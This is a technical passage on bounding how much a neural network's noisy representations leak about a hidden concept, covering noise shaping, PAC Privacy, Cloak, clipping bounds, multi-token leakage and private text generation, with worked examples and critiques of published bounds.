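The total noise is the trace of Σ, which is the sum of its variances and the average squared length of the noise vector. To minimise it for a budget of ε nats, we can first simplify the bound. Since ln(1 + x) ≤ x, the log-determinant is at most tr(SΣ⁻¹), so it is enough to require ½ tr(SΣ⁻¹) = ε. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality for matrices then gives

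(tr S^½)² ≤ tr(SΣ⁻¹) · tr(Σ) = 2ε · tr(Σ).

The total noise is therefore at least (Σⱼ√λⱼ)²/(2ε). Equality holds when Σ is proportional to S^½, so the noise should have the eigenvectors of S and variances

σⱼ² = √λⱼ · (Σₖ√λₖ)/(2ε).

A direction with 100 times the signal variance gets only 10 times the noise variance.

Suppose S has eigenvalues 100, 1, 1 and 1, and the budget is half a nat. The square roots sum to 13, so the shaped noise has a total variance of 13² = 169. Equal noise requires a variance of 103 in each direction, or 412 in total.

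Both figures use the simplified constraint, which requires more noise than the log-determinant bound does. Optimizing under the log-determinant bound directly gives a slightly different shape, σⱼ² = ½(√(λⱼ² + 4cλⱼ) − λⱼ), with the constant c chosen to meet the budget.

| Noise | Constraint | Variance, strong direction | Variance, each weak direction | Total | Log-determinant bound, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
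| Equal | Simplified | 103 | 103 | 412 | 0.35 |
| Square-root rule | Simplified | 130 | 13 | 169 | 0.40 |
| Equal | Log-determinant | 63 | 63 | 251 | 0.50 |
| Square-root rule, rescaled | Log-determinant | 97 | 9.7 | 127 | 0.50 |
| Optimal shape | Log-determinant | 87 | 12 | 124 | 0.50 |

The square-root rule comes within about 2% of the optimum if the designer rescales it to use the full budget. For budgets small enough to hide a binary concept, the rule is almost optimal.

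How much shaping reduces the total noise depends on how unequal the eigenvalues are. If they are all the same, shaping doesn't reduce it at all. If 768 eigenvalues fall off as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, equal noise needs a total 24 times that of shaped noise. But a smaller total does not guarantee a more useful representation. In the example with four directions, the square-root rule puts more noise on the strongest direction than equal noise does (130 against 103), which hurts performance if the task depends on that direction.

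### Shaping the noise for one concept

With two classes, S_B has a single direction of variation, so the square-root rule puts all the noise along Δ. For class means at ±1 and a budget of 0.01 bits, the typical length of the noise vector in 768 dimensions falls from 235 to 8.5. Putting all the noise along Δ is safe only if nothing else in H reveals the concept. That condition failed in the earlier example with a correlated task label.

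The pairing argument behind the Wasserstein bound gives a safer shape. For any coupling of the two classes, let D = a₁ − a₀ be the difference between paired points, and define T = p(1−p) E[DDᵀ]. The same steps, with Σ in place of equal noise, give

I(Z; H + N) ≤ ½ ln(1 + tr(TΣ⁻¹)).

This bound contains a trace instead of a determinant, so the square-root rule exactly minimises the total noise variance needed to satisfy it. The best noise covariance is T^½ · tr(T^½)/(e^{2ε} − 1), and its total variance is (tr T^½)²/(e^{2ε} − 1).

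In the example with the correlated task label, equal noise needs a total variance of 34 to meet a budget of 0.05 nats. The shaped noise needs 25, with variances of 13.3 and 11.4 on the two activations and a correlation of 0.62 between them. The positive correlation puts most of the noise along the diagonal, where the two activations give the same evidence about the concept. The designer doesn't have to assume that the classes differ by a shift, but in many dimensions T is as hard to estimate as the Wasserstein distance.

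### PAC Privacy

Xiao and Devadas turned the log-determinant bound into an automatic procedure for any computation that a designer can run repeatedly. They call the guarantee *PAC Privacy*, after the "probably approximately correct" framework of learning theory. A user draws data X from a known distribution and releases a computation's output. An attacker who knows the distribution and the computation then tries to infer something about X, and the designer chooses what counts as success. If the attacker's best success rate is s₀ before seeing the output and s afterwards, then

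s ln(s/s₀) + (1−s) ln((1−s)/(1−s₀)) ≤ I(X; output).

For example, an attacker who must identify one of 100 equally likely items succeeds 1% of the time by guessing, and at most 36% of the time after seeing an output that carries 1 nat of information about the item. For a balanced binary concept, the inequality becomes h(e) ≥ ln 2 − I, which we derived earlier from Fano's inequality.

Xiao and Devadas mainly considered training sets as the input, with a statistic or a trained model as the output. For a representation, X is a single text and the computation is the network up to the chosen layer. The designer sets a maximum output length r, a small safety margin c and a two-part budget, v + β, then follows these steps.

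1. Draw m inputs from the data distribution, run the network on each one and record the d-dimensional outputs.
2. Compute the covariance matrix of the outputs, with its eigenvectors and eigenvalues λ̂ⱼ.
3. Check that every eigenvalue above c differs from all the others by more than r√(dc) + 2c.
4. If it does, add 10cv/β to every eigenvalue, and apply the square-root rule to the padded values with a budget of v.
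5. If it does not, add noise of variance (Σⱼλ̂ⱼ + dc)/(2v) in every direction.

The padding is necessary because the sample may show too little variation in some direction, and a direction that happened not to vary in the sample would otherwise get no noise. The check in step 3 is there because, when two eigenvalues are close, a sample identifies the plane of their eigenvectors but not the eigenvectors themselves, so the designer can't be sure of adding the noise in the right directions. Xiao and Devadas leave open whether a better analysis could remove the check.

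#### What the confidence covers

With enough simulations, the procedure keeps the leakage at or below v + β with confidence 1 − γ. The m inputs are drawn at random, and in at most a fraction γ of runs, the sample is so unrepresentative that the noise may be too weak. The confidence level is not the fraction of people the noise protects or how often an attacker fails. The guarantee assumes that the users' texts come from the distribution used in the simulations.

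The theorem requires outputs no longer than r because no sample can rule out rare, very large values. Suppose one text in a million produces an activation of 10,000. These texts add 100 to the variance, but a sample of 10,000 texts contains none of them 99% of the time. A designer who treats the sample variance as the true one would add far too little noise. Clipping the activations to a fixed maximum length prevents this error.

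The number of simulations is a serious obstacle for wide layers. The theorem requires

c ≥ κr (max{√(a/m), a/m} + √(d ln(4/γ)/m)), with a = d + ln(4/γ),

where κ is a universal constant whose value the theorem does not give. Take d = 768, r = 1, γ = 0.01 and c = 10⁻⁶. Even if κ were 1, this would take about 10¹⁶ simulations. The check in step 3 would also require gaps of at least 0.028 around every eigenvalue above 10⁻⁶. Since the eigenvalues sum to at most 1, no more than eight of them could exceed 10⁻⁶. Xiao and Devadas expect the check to fail very rarely in practice, but for a layer of this width it would fail unless almost all the variation lay in a few directions.

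Another procedure needs less computation and uses only distances. The designer draws m pairs of inputs, computes the average squared distance ψ between their outputs, and adds noise of variance (ψ + c)/(2v) in every direction. This takes 8r⁴ ln(1/γ)/c² pairs regardless of the dimension, or about 370,000 for r = 1, γ = 0.01 and c = 0.01. The procedure adds more noise because the average squared distance between two outputs is twice the sum of the eigenvalues. In the example with eigenvalues 100, 1, 1 and 1, the total noise variance is 824, about twice that of the equal noise and five times that of the shaped noise.

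Zhang and Vorobeychik (2025), in *Breaking the Gaussian Barrier*, describe a variant by Sridhar, Xiao and Devadas that avoids estimating eigenvectors. The designer fixes a set of perpendicular axes in advance, estimates only the variance Sⱼⱼ along each one, and applies the square-root rule to these variances. By Hadamard's inequality, for noise that is independent along the axes,

det(I + SΣ⁻¹) ≤ Πⱼ (1 + Sⱼⱼ/σⱼ²),

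so the result is valid for any choice of axes. A poor choice wastes noise. Suppose two activations each have variance 50.5 and a covariance of 49.5, which makes the eigenvalues 100 and 1. For half a nat, the rule gives a total of 121 along the eigenvectors but 202 along the activations themselves, the same as equal noise. The designer stops simulating when the estimated variances settle down, so the guarantee depends on those estimates being accurate.

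#### Experiments with PAC Privacy

In one of Xiao and Devadas's examples from 2023, each of the 60,000 images in CIFAR-10 is included in a dataset with probability one half, and the output is the average image, which has 3,072 values. When the output could reveal at most 1 nat about which images were included, the shaped noise had an average length of 0.28. The distance-based procedure added noise with an average length of 3.94, about 200 times as large when squared. A method that protects against the worst possible dataset added noise with an average length of 17.7.

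They also trained a small network on a random half of the 70,000 MNIST digits and added noise to its final weights. A noise vector of length 3.7 kept the information about the training set within 1 nat and reduced accuracy from 94.8% to 93.5%. The drop in accuracy is small partly because different halves of MNIST lead to similar weights. Representations of single texts lack this advantage because they are supposed to differ from one text to the next.

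A budget of 1 nat is also far too large for a binary concept, since it exceeds the label's entropy. Under the square-root rule, reducing the budget from 0.5 to 0.005 nats multiplies the total noise by 100.

### How far the bound overestimates the leakage

Zhang and Vorobeychik identified exactly how much the log-determinant bound overestimates. Let P be the true distribution of H + N, and G the Gaussian with the same mean and covariance. Then

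½ ln det(I + SΣ⁻¹) − I(H; H + N) = D(P‖G).

The left-hand side is the entropy of G minus the entropy of P, which equals this divergence by the earlier proof that a Gaussian maximises entropy. The bound is therefore exact only if H + N is Gaussian, which requires H to be Gaussian too.

The identity lets a designer improve the stated leakage without changing the noise. Any proven lower limit on D(P‖G) can be subtracted from the log-determinant. Zhang and Vorobeychik propose two such limits, both of which a designer can estimate from samples:

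- For any function f, D(P‖G) ≥ E_P[f] − ln E_G[e^f]. The designer trains a function f on part of the sample, evaluates this expression on the rest and subtracts an allowance for sampling error.
- The divergence is at least SW²/(2λ_max), where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of S + Σ. SW is the sliced Wasserstein distance, which averages squared one-dimensional W2 distances over random directions.

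The gain can be worthwhile when the noise is weak. In the earlier example with class means at ±1, it is up to a quarter of a bit at σ = 0.5, but almost nothing at σ = 3.

The Gaussian approximation is only one source of wasted noise. Xiao and Devadas consider the average of n Gaussian data points when the designer wants to protect only one of them. The other points already act as noise, so a budget of at least d/(n−1) nats requires no added noise. Their procedure still adds some because it limits the information about all n points together.

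#### Residual-PAC Privacy

Zhang and Vorobeychik propose a more ambitious approach, which is to search for the noise distribution that uses the whole budget. They call it *Residual-PAC Privacy* because it measures the uncertainty that remains after the release rather than the information leaked. When X has finite entropy, requiring its remaining entropy to be at least ent(X) − ε is equivalent to requiring I(X; H + N) ≤ ε.

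The method finds the noise through a game between two players. A follower trains a decoder π, which assigns probabilities to the possible inputs X given the noisy output H + N, to minimise the average loss −ln π(X | H + N). The best possible decoder's loss equals the remaining entropy of X. A leader chooses the noise distribution that minimises the average squared length of N while keeping this loss above the target. In practice, the algorithm alternates between training a neural decoder and adjusting the noise, with a penalty for missing the target.

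If the players can use any noise distribution and any decoder, this is a convex problem, and its solution never needs more noise than the log-determinant method. A neural decoder weakens the guarantee because its loss is at least the remaining entropy. A poor decoder therefore makes the output look more private than it is, and the leader responds by reducing the noise. A high decoder loss, like a failed probe, does not prove that the information is absent. If the learned noise is Gaussian, a designer can certify it with the log-determinant bound, but this loses much of the reduction in noise.

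Their experiments added noise to the final scores of four classifiers. Without noise, these were 72% accurate on CIFAR-10, 59% on CIFAR-100, 98% on MNIST and 97% on the news articles of AG News. At every budget, the game added less noise and gave higher accuracy than the log-determinant method and the fixed-axes variant, although the three were close on MNIST and AG News when the budget was loose. The game also needed the least noise to release averages of two small tables, one on iris flowers and one on rice grains. This second comparison included differential privacy, and all methods were set to the same limit on how well an attacker could tell who was in the data.

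The target and measured remaining entropies agreed closely, which Zhang and Vorobeychik take as a reliable guarantee. But the measured value is an estimate, and the classifiers had only 4 to 100 output scores, far fewer than the number of activations in a hidden layer. Preserving accuracy also requires large budgets. By Fano's inequality, an output that identifies one of ten equally common digits with 98.4% accuracy carries at least 2.2 nats, enough to reveal three balanced binary attributes completely.

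Zhang and Vorobeychik also argue that, up to some threshold, the best noise lies only in directions that don't affect the predicted class. This can't be right for continuous outputs, because a direction without noise would reveal the output's exact position along it, and the information would be infinite.

### Learning the noise from the task

The square-root rule looks only at the variation in H and ignores what the recipient needs. Mireshghallah, Taram and colleagues (2021), in *Not All Features Are Equal*, took the task into account by learning how much noise each feature tolerates. Their system, *Cloak*, protects an image that a user sends to a remote classifier. It keeps the classifier fixed and trains a noise level σᵢ for every feature, usually one colour value of one pixel. The training loss is

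−ln((1/n) Σᵢσᵢ²) + λ · (the classifier's average loss on noisy images),

where n is the number of features and λ sets the balance between privacy and accuracy. A cap on each σᵢ prevents a few features from absorbing all the noise. After training, most noise levels are close to either zero or the cap. Cloak then replaces the features that tolerated a lot of noise with constants, which it trains to keep the classifier accurate.

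Mireshghallah and colleagues report that, on average across three image datasets, Cloak reduced the mutual information between the original and released images by 85.01%, with a 1.42% loss of accuracy. On MNIST, where the task was to tell whether a digit is greater than five, the reduction was 93%, with a 0.5% loss of accuracy. For classifying gender from photographs of faces, it was 85%, with a 2.7% loss. Adding equal noise to all pixels gave much lower accuracy for the same reduction. They also applied Cloak to the last convolutional layer of a digit classifier, where it removed 18.4% more information than an earlier method, Shredder, with almost no loss of accuracy.

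These reductions are estimates from a software toolbox, not proven bounds. The toolbox could not handle all the values in a colour image at once, so Mireshghallah and colleagues estimated the information separately for red, green and blue and averaged the results. Each channel still has 1,024 values, and sample-based estimates are unreliable in that many dimensions. Even a true reduction of 85% would not guarantee protection for a particular concept, because the remaining 15% of an image's information could easily include one bit about gender or age.

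#### The printed bound and the training loss

Mireshghallah and colleagues do derive an upper bound, but they print it as

½ ln((2πe)ⁿ Πᵢ(1 + λᵢ/σᵢ²)).

The factor (2πe)ⁿ should have cancelled, as it does in the derivation above. Leaving it in adds 1.42 nats per feature, or about 4,360 nats for a 32 × 32 colour image, however strong the noise is. This constant doesn't affect which noise levels are best, but it makes the bound useless as a certificate.

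A separate problem is that the product pairs the eigenvalues of the image covariance with the noise levels of individual pixels, which is correct only if the eigenvectors line up with the pixels. For the two activations with variance 50.5 and covariance 49.5, adding noise with variances 1 and 100 gives a log-determinant bound of 1.99 nats. Without the extra factor, the printed formula gives 2.31 or 0.69 nats, depending on which eigenvalue is paired with which activation, so it can be far too low. Replacing each eigenvalue with the activation's own variance gives 2.18 nats, which is a valid bound by Hadamard's inequality.

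The training loss leaves out the signal variances and rewards only the average noise variance. Suppose two independent features each have variance 1. Noise variances of 12.5 and 12.5 have almost the same average as 25 and 0.0001, so the first term of the loss is almost the same. But the log-determinant bound is 0.08 nats for the first pair and 4.6 for the second, because a feature with almost no noise reveals almost everything about itself. Minimising this loss therefore doesn't necessarily reduce the leakage.

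#### Attackers who retrain

The tests with attackers are more informative. The task was to detect smiles in celebrity photographs, while the attackers tried to detect eyeglasses and black hair. When Cloak suppressed 95.6% of the features, the accuracy of attackers whose classifiers were trained on ordinary photographs fell to about 50%, and smile accuracy fell by 5.16%. The accuracy of attackers who retrained on the released images fell to 50% only when Cloak suppressed 98.3% of the features, which lowered smile accuracy to 78.9%, from about 92% without protection.

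The eyeglasses were harder to hide than the hair because the pixels useful for detecting them overlap more with those useful for detecting a smile. Replacing a pixel with a constant removes its value, but neighbouring pixels may still reveal what it showed. To hide a specific concept, a designer would have to add a leakage term for that concept to the training loss and then calculate a bound for the resulting noise.

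### Projecting before adding noise

A designer can also discard directions completely and add noise only to the rest. Nuradha and Goldfeld, who suggested this remedy for high dimensions, also prove a bound for it. The designer releases AᵀH + N, where A is a matrix with d rows and ℓ columns. If A is fixed and its columns have length 1, noise of variance

σ² ≥ λ_max/(e^{2ε/ℓ} − 1)

is enough for a budget of ε nats, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of S. No projected coordinate can have a variance above λ_max, so Hadamard's inequality limits the leakage to (ℓ/2) ln(1 + λ_max/σ²).

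The theorem uses λ_max even if the projection discards the direction in which H varies most. If the eigenvalues are again 100, 1, 1 and 1 and the designer keeps only the three weak directions, the theorem requires a noise variance of 253 in each for a bound of half a nat. Applying the log-determinant bound to AᵀSA, the covariance of what the designer releases, reduces this to 2.5. The total noise variance is then 7.6, compared with 124 for the best noise on all four directions. Whether this reduction justifies discarding the strongest direction depends on how much the task needs that direction.

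Nuradha and Goldfeld also cover random projections, which don't require knowing the eigenvectors. If the columns of A have mean zero and an average squared length of 1, the noise variance must be at least (λ_max + ‖μ‖²)/(e^{2ε/ℓ} − 1), where μ is the mean representation. Subtracting μ from every representation beforehand removes the ‖μ‖² term. If the entries of A are independent Gaussians with variance 1/d, the average variance of a projected coordinate is tr(S)/d, which is 25.75 in the example. Because the log-determinant is concave, a noise variance of 65 keeps the leakage through three coordinates, averaged over draws of A, within half a nat. This holds even if the attacker knows A, although a particular draw can leak more.

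They recommend tuning ℓ, the number of projected coordinates, to balance privacy against usefulness. If the coordinates have equal variance, each has a signal-to-noise ratio of e^{2ε/ℓ} − 1. For a budget ε of 0.05 nats, this is 0.105 for a single coordinate and 0.010 for each of ten. Projection therefore lets the designer allocate the budget to the directions that matter for the task, but it doesn't increase the total information the recipient can get.

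## Clipped activations, successive layers and many tokens

The bounds so far depend on numbers that a designer estimates from data, such as the concept gap, a covariance matrix or a Wasserstein distance. A designer can avoid these estimates by limiting the length of every representation before adding the noise. The designer chooses a maximum length r and multiplies any longer representation h by r/‖h‖. This *clipping* keeps the vector's direction and guarantees that ‖H‖ ≤ r for every input.

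The leakage bound follows from the standard capacity formula for a Gaussian channel with d coordinates, which Polyanskiy and Wu (2015), in *Dissipation of information in channels with input constraints*, use for signals of limited power. For clipped representations it gives

I(H; H + N) ≤ (d/2) ln(1 + r²/(dσ²)) ≤ r²/(2σ²),

where the last step uses ln(1 + x) ≤ x. By the data processing inequality, I(Z; H + N) is also at most r²/(2σ²) nats, for any concept Z. Both r and σ are settings that the designer chooses.

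There is also a bound that compares the leakage with what the representation revealed before the noise. It takes three steps.

1. Take two clipped representations x and x′. The noise turns each into a Gaussian cloud. The *total variation distance* between the clouds, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event, is 1 − 2Q(‖x − x′‖/(2σ)).
2. Clipped representations are at most 2r apart, so this distance is at most 1 − 2Q(r/σ).
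3. Dobrushin proved that the worst pair of points sets the limit for all pairs of distributions. The noise therefore multiplies the total variation distance between any two distributions by at most 1 − 2Q(r/σ). A later theorem extends the same factor to mutual information.

The result is

I(Z; H + N) ≤ (1 − 2Q(r/σ)) · I(Z; H).

Information theorists call this a *strong data processing inequality* and the factor a *contraction coefficient*. *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2015) shows that if the factor is 0.68, for example, the noisy representation is never more informative than a channel that delivers H intact 68% of the time and nothing otherwise.

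For a balanced binary concept, the pairing argument behind the Wasserstein bound gives the exact worst case. Once the attacker knows the pair of points, the concept only determines which of the two H is, and clipping keeps them at most 2r apart. Leakage is therefore greatest when H is always at one point for one class and at the opposite point, 2r away, for the other. This is the earlier example with class means at ±1, rescaled by r.

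| Noise σ | r²/(2σ²), bits | Factor 1 − 2Q(r/σ) | Worst case for a balanced concept, bits | Best attacker's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 84% |
| 3r | 0.080 | 0.26 | 0.076 | 63% |
| 10r | 0.0072 | 0.08 | 0.0072 | 54% |

If H fully reveals a balanced concept, the factor limits the leakage to 0.68 bits at σ = r, slightly below the capacity bound of 0.72. At σ = 10r the limit is 0.08 bits, eleven times the capacity bound. The factor then gives the smaller limit only if H contained less than 0.09 bits about the concept before the noise was added, which cannot be established from samples. The factor is mainly useful when information passes through several noisy steps.

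Clipping bounds require a lot of noise. In 4,096 dimensions, noise with σ = 10r has a typical length of 640r. If the activations have variance 1, a typical representation has length 64, and clipping at r = 64 means using σ = 640 for every activation. If the concept only shifted the class means to ±1, the concept formula would give the same 0.0072 bits with σ = 10. The clipping bound also limits the legitimate recipient to 54% accuracy on a balanced task label. Projecting onto ten directions first would reduce the typical length to about 3.2 and σ to about 32, but the recipient would lose all the information in the other directions.

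### What the attacker already knows

In return, clipping protects against attackers with outside knowledge. Let S be anything an attacker knows apart from the release, provided it is independent of the noise. Among inputs with S = s, every representation still has length at most r, so the same derivation applies and

I(Z; H + N | S) ≤ r²/(2σ²).

The release therefore adds at most r²/(2σ²) nats to what S already revealed. For example, someone who can guess Z with 90% accuracy from the task label could reach at most 92.9% if the release adds 0.005 nats.

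A bound fitted to class statistics can fail here, because S can change those statistics. In the earlier example of two coin tosses, Z and Y, the release H shows only whether they differ (their *exclusive-or*). The concept gap and the Wasserstein distance are both zero, so formulas based on them give a noise level of zero. But if H is coded as ±1, someone who knows Y sees one concept class at −1 and the other at +1. With r = 1 and σ = 10, the clipping bound limits the leakage to 0.0072 bits whether or not the attacker knows Y.

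The one-direction formula does not cover all outside knowledge, even though its derivation gives the attacker the whole residual R. In this example R is the exclusive-or, which is independent of Z, so the formula's assumption holds. R alone reveals nothing about Z, but an attacker who also knows Y can use R to learn about Z.

Sizing the noise within each value of Y, as described earlier, accounts only for an attacker who knows Y. A designer would have to do the same for every other fact an attacker might know. In He and colleagues' experiments on celebrity photographs, the difference between audits that ignored the task label and audits that used it grew as the association between the task and the hidden attribute strengthened.

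### Noise at every layer

Suppose each layer of a network clips its output to length r, adds fresh noise and passes on only the result. The factors then multiply, so after L layers

I(Z; T_L) ≤ (1 − 2Q(r/σ))^L · h(p),

where T_L is the noisy output of layer L and h(p) is the entropy of the label. With σ = r, ten layers leave at most 2.2% of a label's information. The same factor applies to total variation distance, which limits an attacker's accuracy on a balanced concept to 51.1%.

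Spreading the noise over several layers gives a lower bound than adding it all in one layer. With a total noise variance of 10r², the capacity bound is 0.022 bits for ten layers and 0.072 bits for one. But the ten layers also leave at most 2.2% of the information about the task label.

The factor can overstate how much information gets through. Polyanskiy and Wu note that a channel that flips a bit with probability δ contracts total variation by a factor of 1 − 2δ but mutual information by a factor of (1 − 2δ)². If each of the ten layers passed on only one bit, with a 16% chance of flipping it, at most 0.05% of the information would remain.

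*Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (He, Yu and Goldfeld, 2024) applies these factors to the noisy networks described earlier to bound the gap between training and test error. This gap depends on how much information the trained weights share with each training example. Every noisy layer with bounded activations multiplies the part of this information that comes from the input by a factor below 1. The paper treats the training label separately because it does not pass through the noisy layers. A layer without randomness has a factor of 1, so depth alone does not guarantee that this information shrinks.

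For d activations of size at most 1, the printed formula is 1 − 2Q(√(2d)/(2σ)). This bound is valid for the sigmoid, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, but it is too small for tanh. Two vectors of d tanh outputs can be 2√d apart, which gives 1 − 2Q(√d/σ). For a single tanh neuron with σ = 1, the printed formula gives 0.52, but the total variation coefficient is 0.68. A designer should therefore use the version based on the clipping length.

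In wide layers with ordinary noise levels, these factors are so close to 1 that they are almost useless. Ten tanh neurons can produce a vector of length 3.2, and with σ = 0.1 the factor differs from 1 by less than 10⁻²⁰⁰. To get a factor of 0.68 with 768 tanh neurons, the noise needs a standard deviation of 28, although the activations only range from −1 to 1. Dropout has the same problem. He, Yu and Goldfeld calculate its factor as 1 − δᵈ for d activations and dropout probability δ, which is 1 − 2⁻⁷⁶⁸ for 768 activations and a dropout probability of one half.

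A wide layer can preserve information this well because it can repeat a concept across many activations. Suppose all 768 activations are +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the noise has σ = 1. The next layer can average them and restore the correct signs with an error probability below 10⁻¹⁶⁸. Polyanskiy and Wu prove that communicating reliably at a constant rate per activation through n noisy layers requires the width to grow at least as fast as log n. Even a very deep network can meet this condition with ordinary layer widths.

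#### Limiting only the average length

A designer might limit the average squared length of the representations instead of clipping each one, for example with a penalty during training. The contraction coefficient is then 1, however small the average. Polyanskiy and Wu prove that information still disappears over a long enough chain, but their bound on what remains after n layers shrinks only in proportion to (log log n)/(log n). For a message that is a single Gaussian number, some choice of layers makes information decay this slowly, so no general bound can shrink at a faster rate.

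The decay is slow because a network can use rare, very large activations. Suppose the noise has variance 1 and the average squared activation is limited to about 1. A layer can send 10 for 1% of inputs and 0 for the rest. The next layer sends 10 if the noisy value it receives is above 5, and 0 otherwise. The probability of an error at each layer is about 3 in 10 million, so more than 99% of the original 0.08 bits remains after 100 layers. If every activation were between −1 and 1, the contraction bound after 100 layers would be below 10⁻¹⁶ bits.

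The large value must be slightly above √(8 ln n) to survive n layers. Because the average is limited, the network can use this value for only about 1 in 8 ln n inputs, and the entropy of such a rare event gives the (log log n)/(log n) rate.

Calmon and colleagues show that a one-dimensional channel of this kind always loses some information, but sometimes very little. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, if t nats remain, the loss at the next step can be as small as roughly exp(−(1/t) ln(1/t)), which is about 10⁻¹⁰ nats for t = 0.1. They also prove that in infinitely many dimensions, limiting average power does not guarantee any loss beyond what the capacity limit imposes.

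### Tokens and repeated queries

A language model computes a representation for every token, so an observer usually sees many noisy vectors from the same text. Suppose n of them contain the same concept signal:

ZΔ + N₁, ZΔ + N₂, …, ZΔ + Nₙ,

with independent noise of variance σ² in each. The attacker can average them without losing any information about Z. Averaging leaves the signal unchanged and divides the noise variance by n, so the bound becomes

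½ ln(1 + n · SNR).

For class means at ±1 and σ = 10, the SNR of one token is 0.01.

| Tokens | Total SNR | Leakage bound, bits | Best attacker's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0072 | 54% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.069 | 62% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.5 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1 (the label's entropy) | 99.9% |

Applying the single-token bound to a passage of 100 tokens underestimates the possible leakage by a factor of about 70. For a passage of n tokens, the noise variance has to be n times as large to keep the total leakage within the limit for one token. If the gap differs between tokens, the sum of the squared gaps replaces n‖Δ‖², so tokens with no trace of the concept add nothing to the total.

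This calculation assumes that the residuals of all the tokens are jointly independent of Z, which the clipping bound does not require. By the chain rule, the information in n noisy vectors is the sum of what each one adds, given the vectors before it. The bound for a single vector holds whatever else is known, including the earlier vectors, so each vector adds at most r²/(2σ²) nats and the total is at most n·r²/(2σ²). This remains true if the model uses earlier noisy outputs to choose what to compute next, or if an attacker chooses each query after seeing the previous answers. With σ = 10r and 100 tokens, the total is at most 0.72 bits.

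#### Repeated and predictable noise

Repeated queries work in the same way. If a server adds fresh noise each time someone requests the same embedding, an attacker can average 100 answers and reduce the noise tenfold. The server can prevent this by storing the first noisy answer and resending it. But a slightly reworded text is a new query that gets fresh noise, and its embedding may contain the same concept.

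Reusing one noise vector N for different inputs is much worse, because an attacker can recover the original representations exactly. Anyone who has the model can submit their own text, compute its representation H and subtract H from the noisy answer to get N. They can then subtract N from every other answer that used it. A predictable random seed has the same effect, because the attacker can generate the noise and subtract it.

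#### Attention to positions without noise

In a transformer, later layers can read the representations of all earlier tokens through attention. If the designer adds noise only to the last token at some layer, the next layer can recover the concept from the earlier tokens.

Polyanskiy and Wu bound the fraction of the information that reaches an observer through a network. It is at most the probability that an intact path from the source to the observer would remain if each node were deleted independently with probability 1 − η, where η is the node's contraction coefficient. A node without noise has η = 1, so its deletion probability is 0. If some path to the observer passes only through such nodes, the bound is 100%, however much noise the designer adds elsewhere.

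Every path from the text to the observer must therefore cross a noisy node. The designer can ensure this by adding noise to all token positions at the same layer and passing only the noisy versions to later layers. For n positions, the path bound gives a factor of 1 − (1 − η)ⁿ. With η = 0.08 and 100 positions, the factor is 99.98%, so the capacity bound of 0.72 bits is more useful.

Each token a model generates uses up more of the budget. The model usually stores its intermediate results for earlier tokens and uses them to compute each new one. The results stored from layers below the noisy layer contain no noise, so each new token produces another noisy view of the original text.

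### Budgeting for generated text

*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani, 2026) applies such a budget to the tokens a language model releases. The secret to be protected is which documents the model was trained on, not a property of the user's text.

The corpus has 2,064 records, mostly Wikipedia articles. The records form 128 overlapping subsets, called worlds, and each record belongs to exactly 64 of them. Each world has its own small set of extra weights, trained on top of the same public model, GPT-2-small. The secret is which world is the real one, so an attacker who guesses whether a record belongs to it starts with a 50% chance of being right.

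1. The public model selects 200 candidate tokens.
2. Each of the 128 models votes for one candidate. The system represents a vote as a vector with a single 1 at the chosen token.
3. The system computes the covariance of the votes, weighting each world by its current probability of being the real one, and applies the square-root rule of PAC Privacy with a budget of b nats.
4. It adds the noise to the real world's vote and releases the token with the largest noisy value.
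5. It updates the probabilities of the worlds from the noisy vector, which it keeps secret.

The last step accounts for what an attacker has learned from earlier tokens, which can make the covariance wrong. The system calculates what someone who had seen all the noisy vectors so far would believe, and sizes the next noise for those beliefs. With this update, a theorem by Zhu and colleagues limits the total leakage after T tokens to bT, even if an attacker chooses the prompts. The calculation is feasible because the system can run all 128 possibilities. A designer hiding a concept in a user's text has no such list of every text the user might have written.

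With b = 2⁻³², the leakage after a million tokens is at most 0.00023 nats, which limits an attacker's success at guessing membership to 51.08%. When the models always chose their most likely token, the public model predicted 38.2% of next tokens in unseen text correctly, the private system 42.4%, and a model trained on all the articles without privacy 43.9%. The private system therefore kept 74% of the non-private model's improvement over the public model.

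Accuracy was almost the same for every budget from 2⁻⁴ to 2⁻³², because the noise affects few tokens. All 128 models agreed at 83% of positions, where the covariance is zero and the system adds no noise. At the other positions, a small budget makes the choice nearly random. For example, if the worlds' votes are split 70% to 30% between two tokens and b = 2⁻¹⁶, the noise has a standard deviation of about 117 along the line between the two votes, which are only 1.4 apart. The real world's choice then wins 50.2% of the time. This randomness reduces accuracy only slightly, because at 70% of the positions where the models disagreed, none had voted for the correct token. When at least one had, the majority was right only about half the time.

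The models can also sample their tokens instead of always taking the most likely one. If each model used its own random numbers, similar models would often disagree by chance, and the system would add unnecessary noise. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani give all the models the same random numbers. The calibrated noise must stay hidden, but the random numbers can be public because they are independent of the secret and the system draws them before sizing the noise.

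They also estimated the leakage directly from the remaining uncertainty about the real world. Over 4,096 tokens with b = 2⁻¹⁶, it was about 0.011 nats, or 17% of the 0.0625 nats calculated by the accounting. They suggest that most of the difference arises because the accounting adds b even for unanimous tokens, which reveal nothing. The estimate is an average over 100 sessions, not a proven limit, so it does not justify using more tokens.

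PMixED, an earlier differentially private system, instead mixes the trained models' predictions with those of the public model. As the number of tokens grows, it has to rely more on the public model. With both systems set to the same limit on membership guessing, Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani found that their system kept 98% of its own non-private improvement from 100 to a million tokens, while PMixED kept at most 56% at 100 tokens and 3% at a million. However, differential privacy is a stronger guarantee, and the small corpus limited PMixED to 32 models instead of its original 80.

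The guarantee limits only what an attacker can learn about which world is real. It assumes the attacker already knows all 2,064 records and all 128 models, so it does not hide that a record is in the corpus. The system can also repeat anything the models agree on. In one test, the 64 models whose worlds contained a planted string were made to vote for its secret token. Without noise, an attacker could tell almost perfectly whether the real world contained the string. With b = 2⁻¹⁶, the attacker's measured advantage was indistinguishable from zero, but the system still released the secret token about half the time.

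## Adding noise compared with deleting the direction

If a concept only shifts representations along one direction, deleting that direction removes all information about the concept. Adding noise always leaves some information, but it has two advantages. It can change the representation less than deletion does, and it still limits how much the representation reveals when the concept also appears outside that direction, where deletion leaves it readable.

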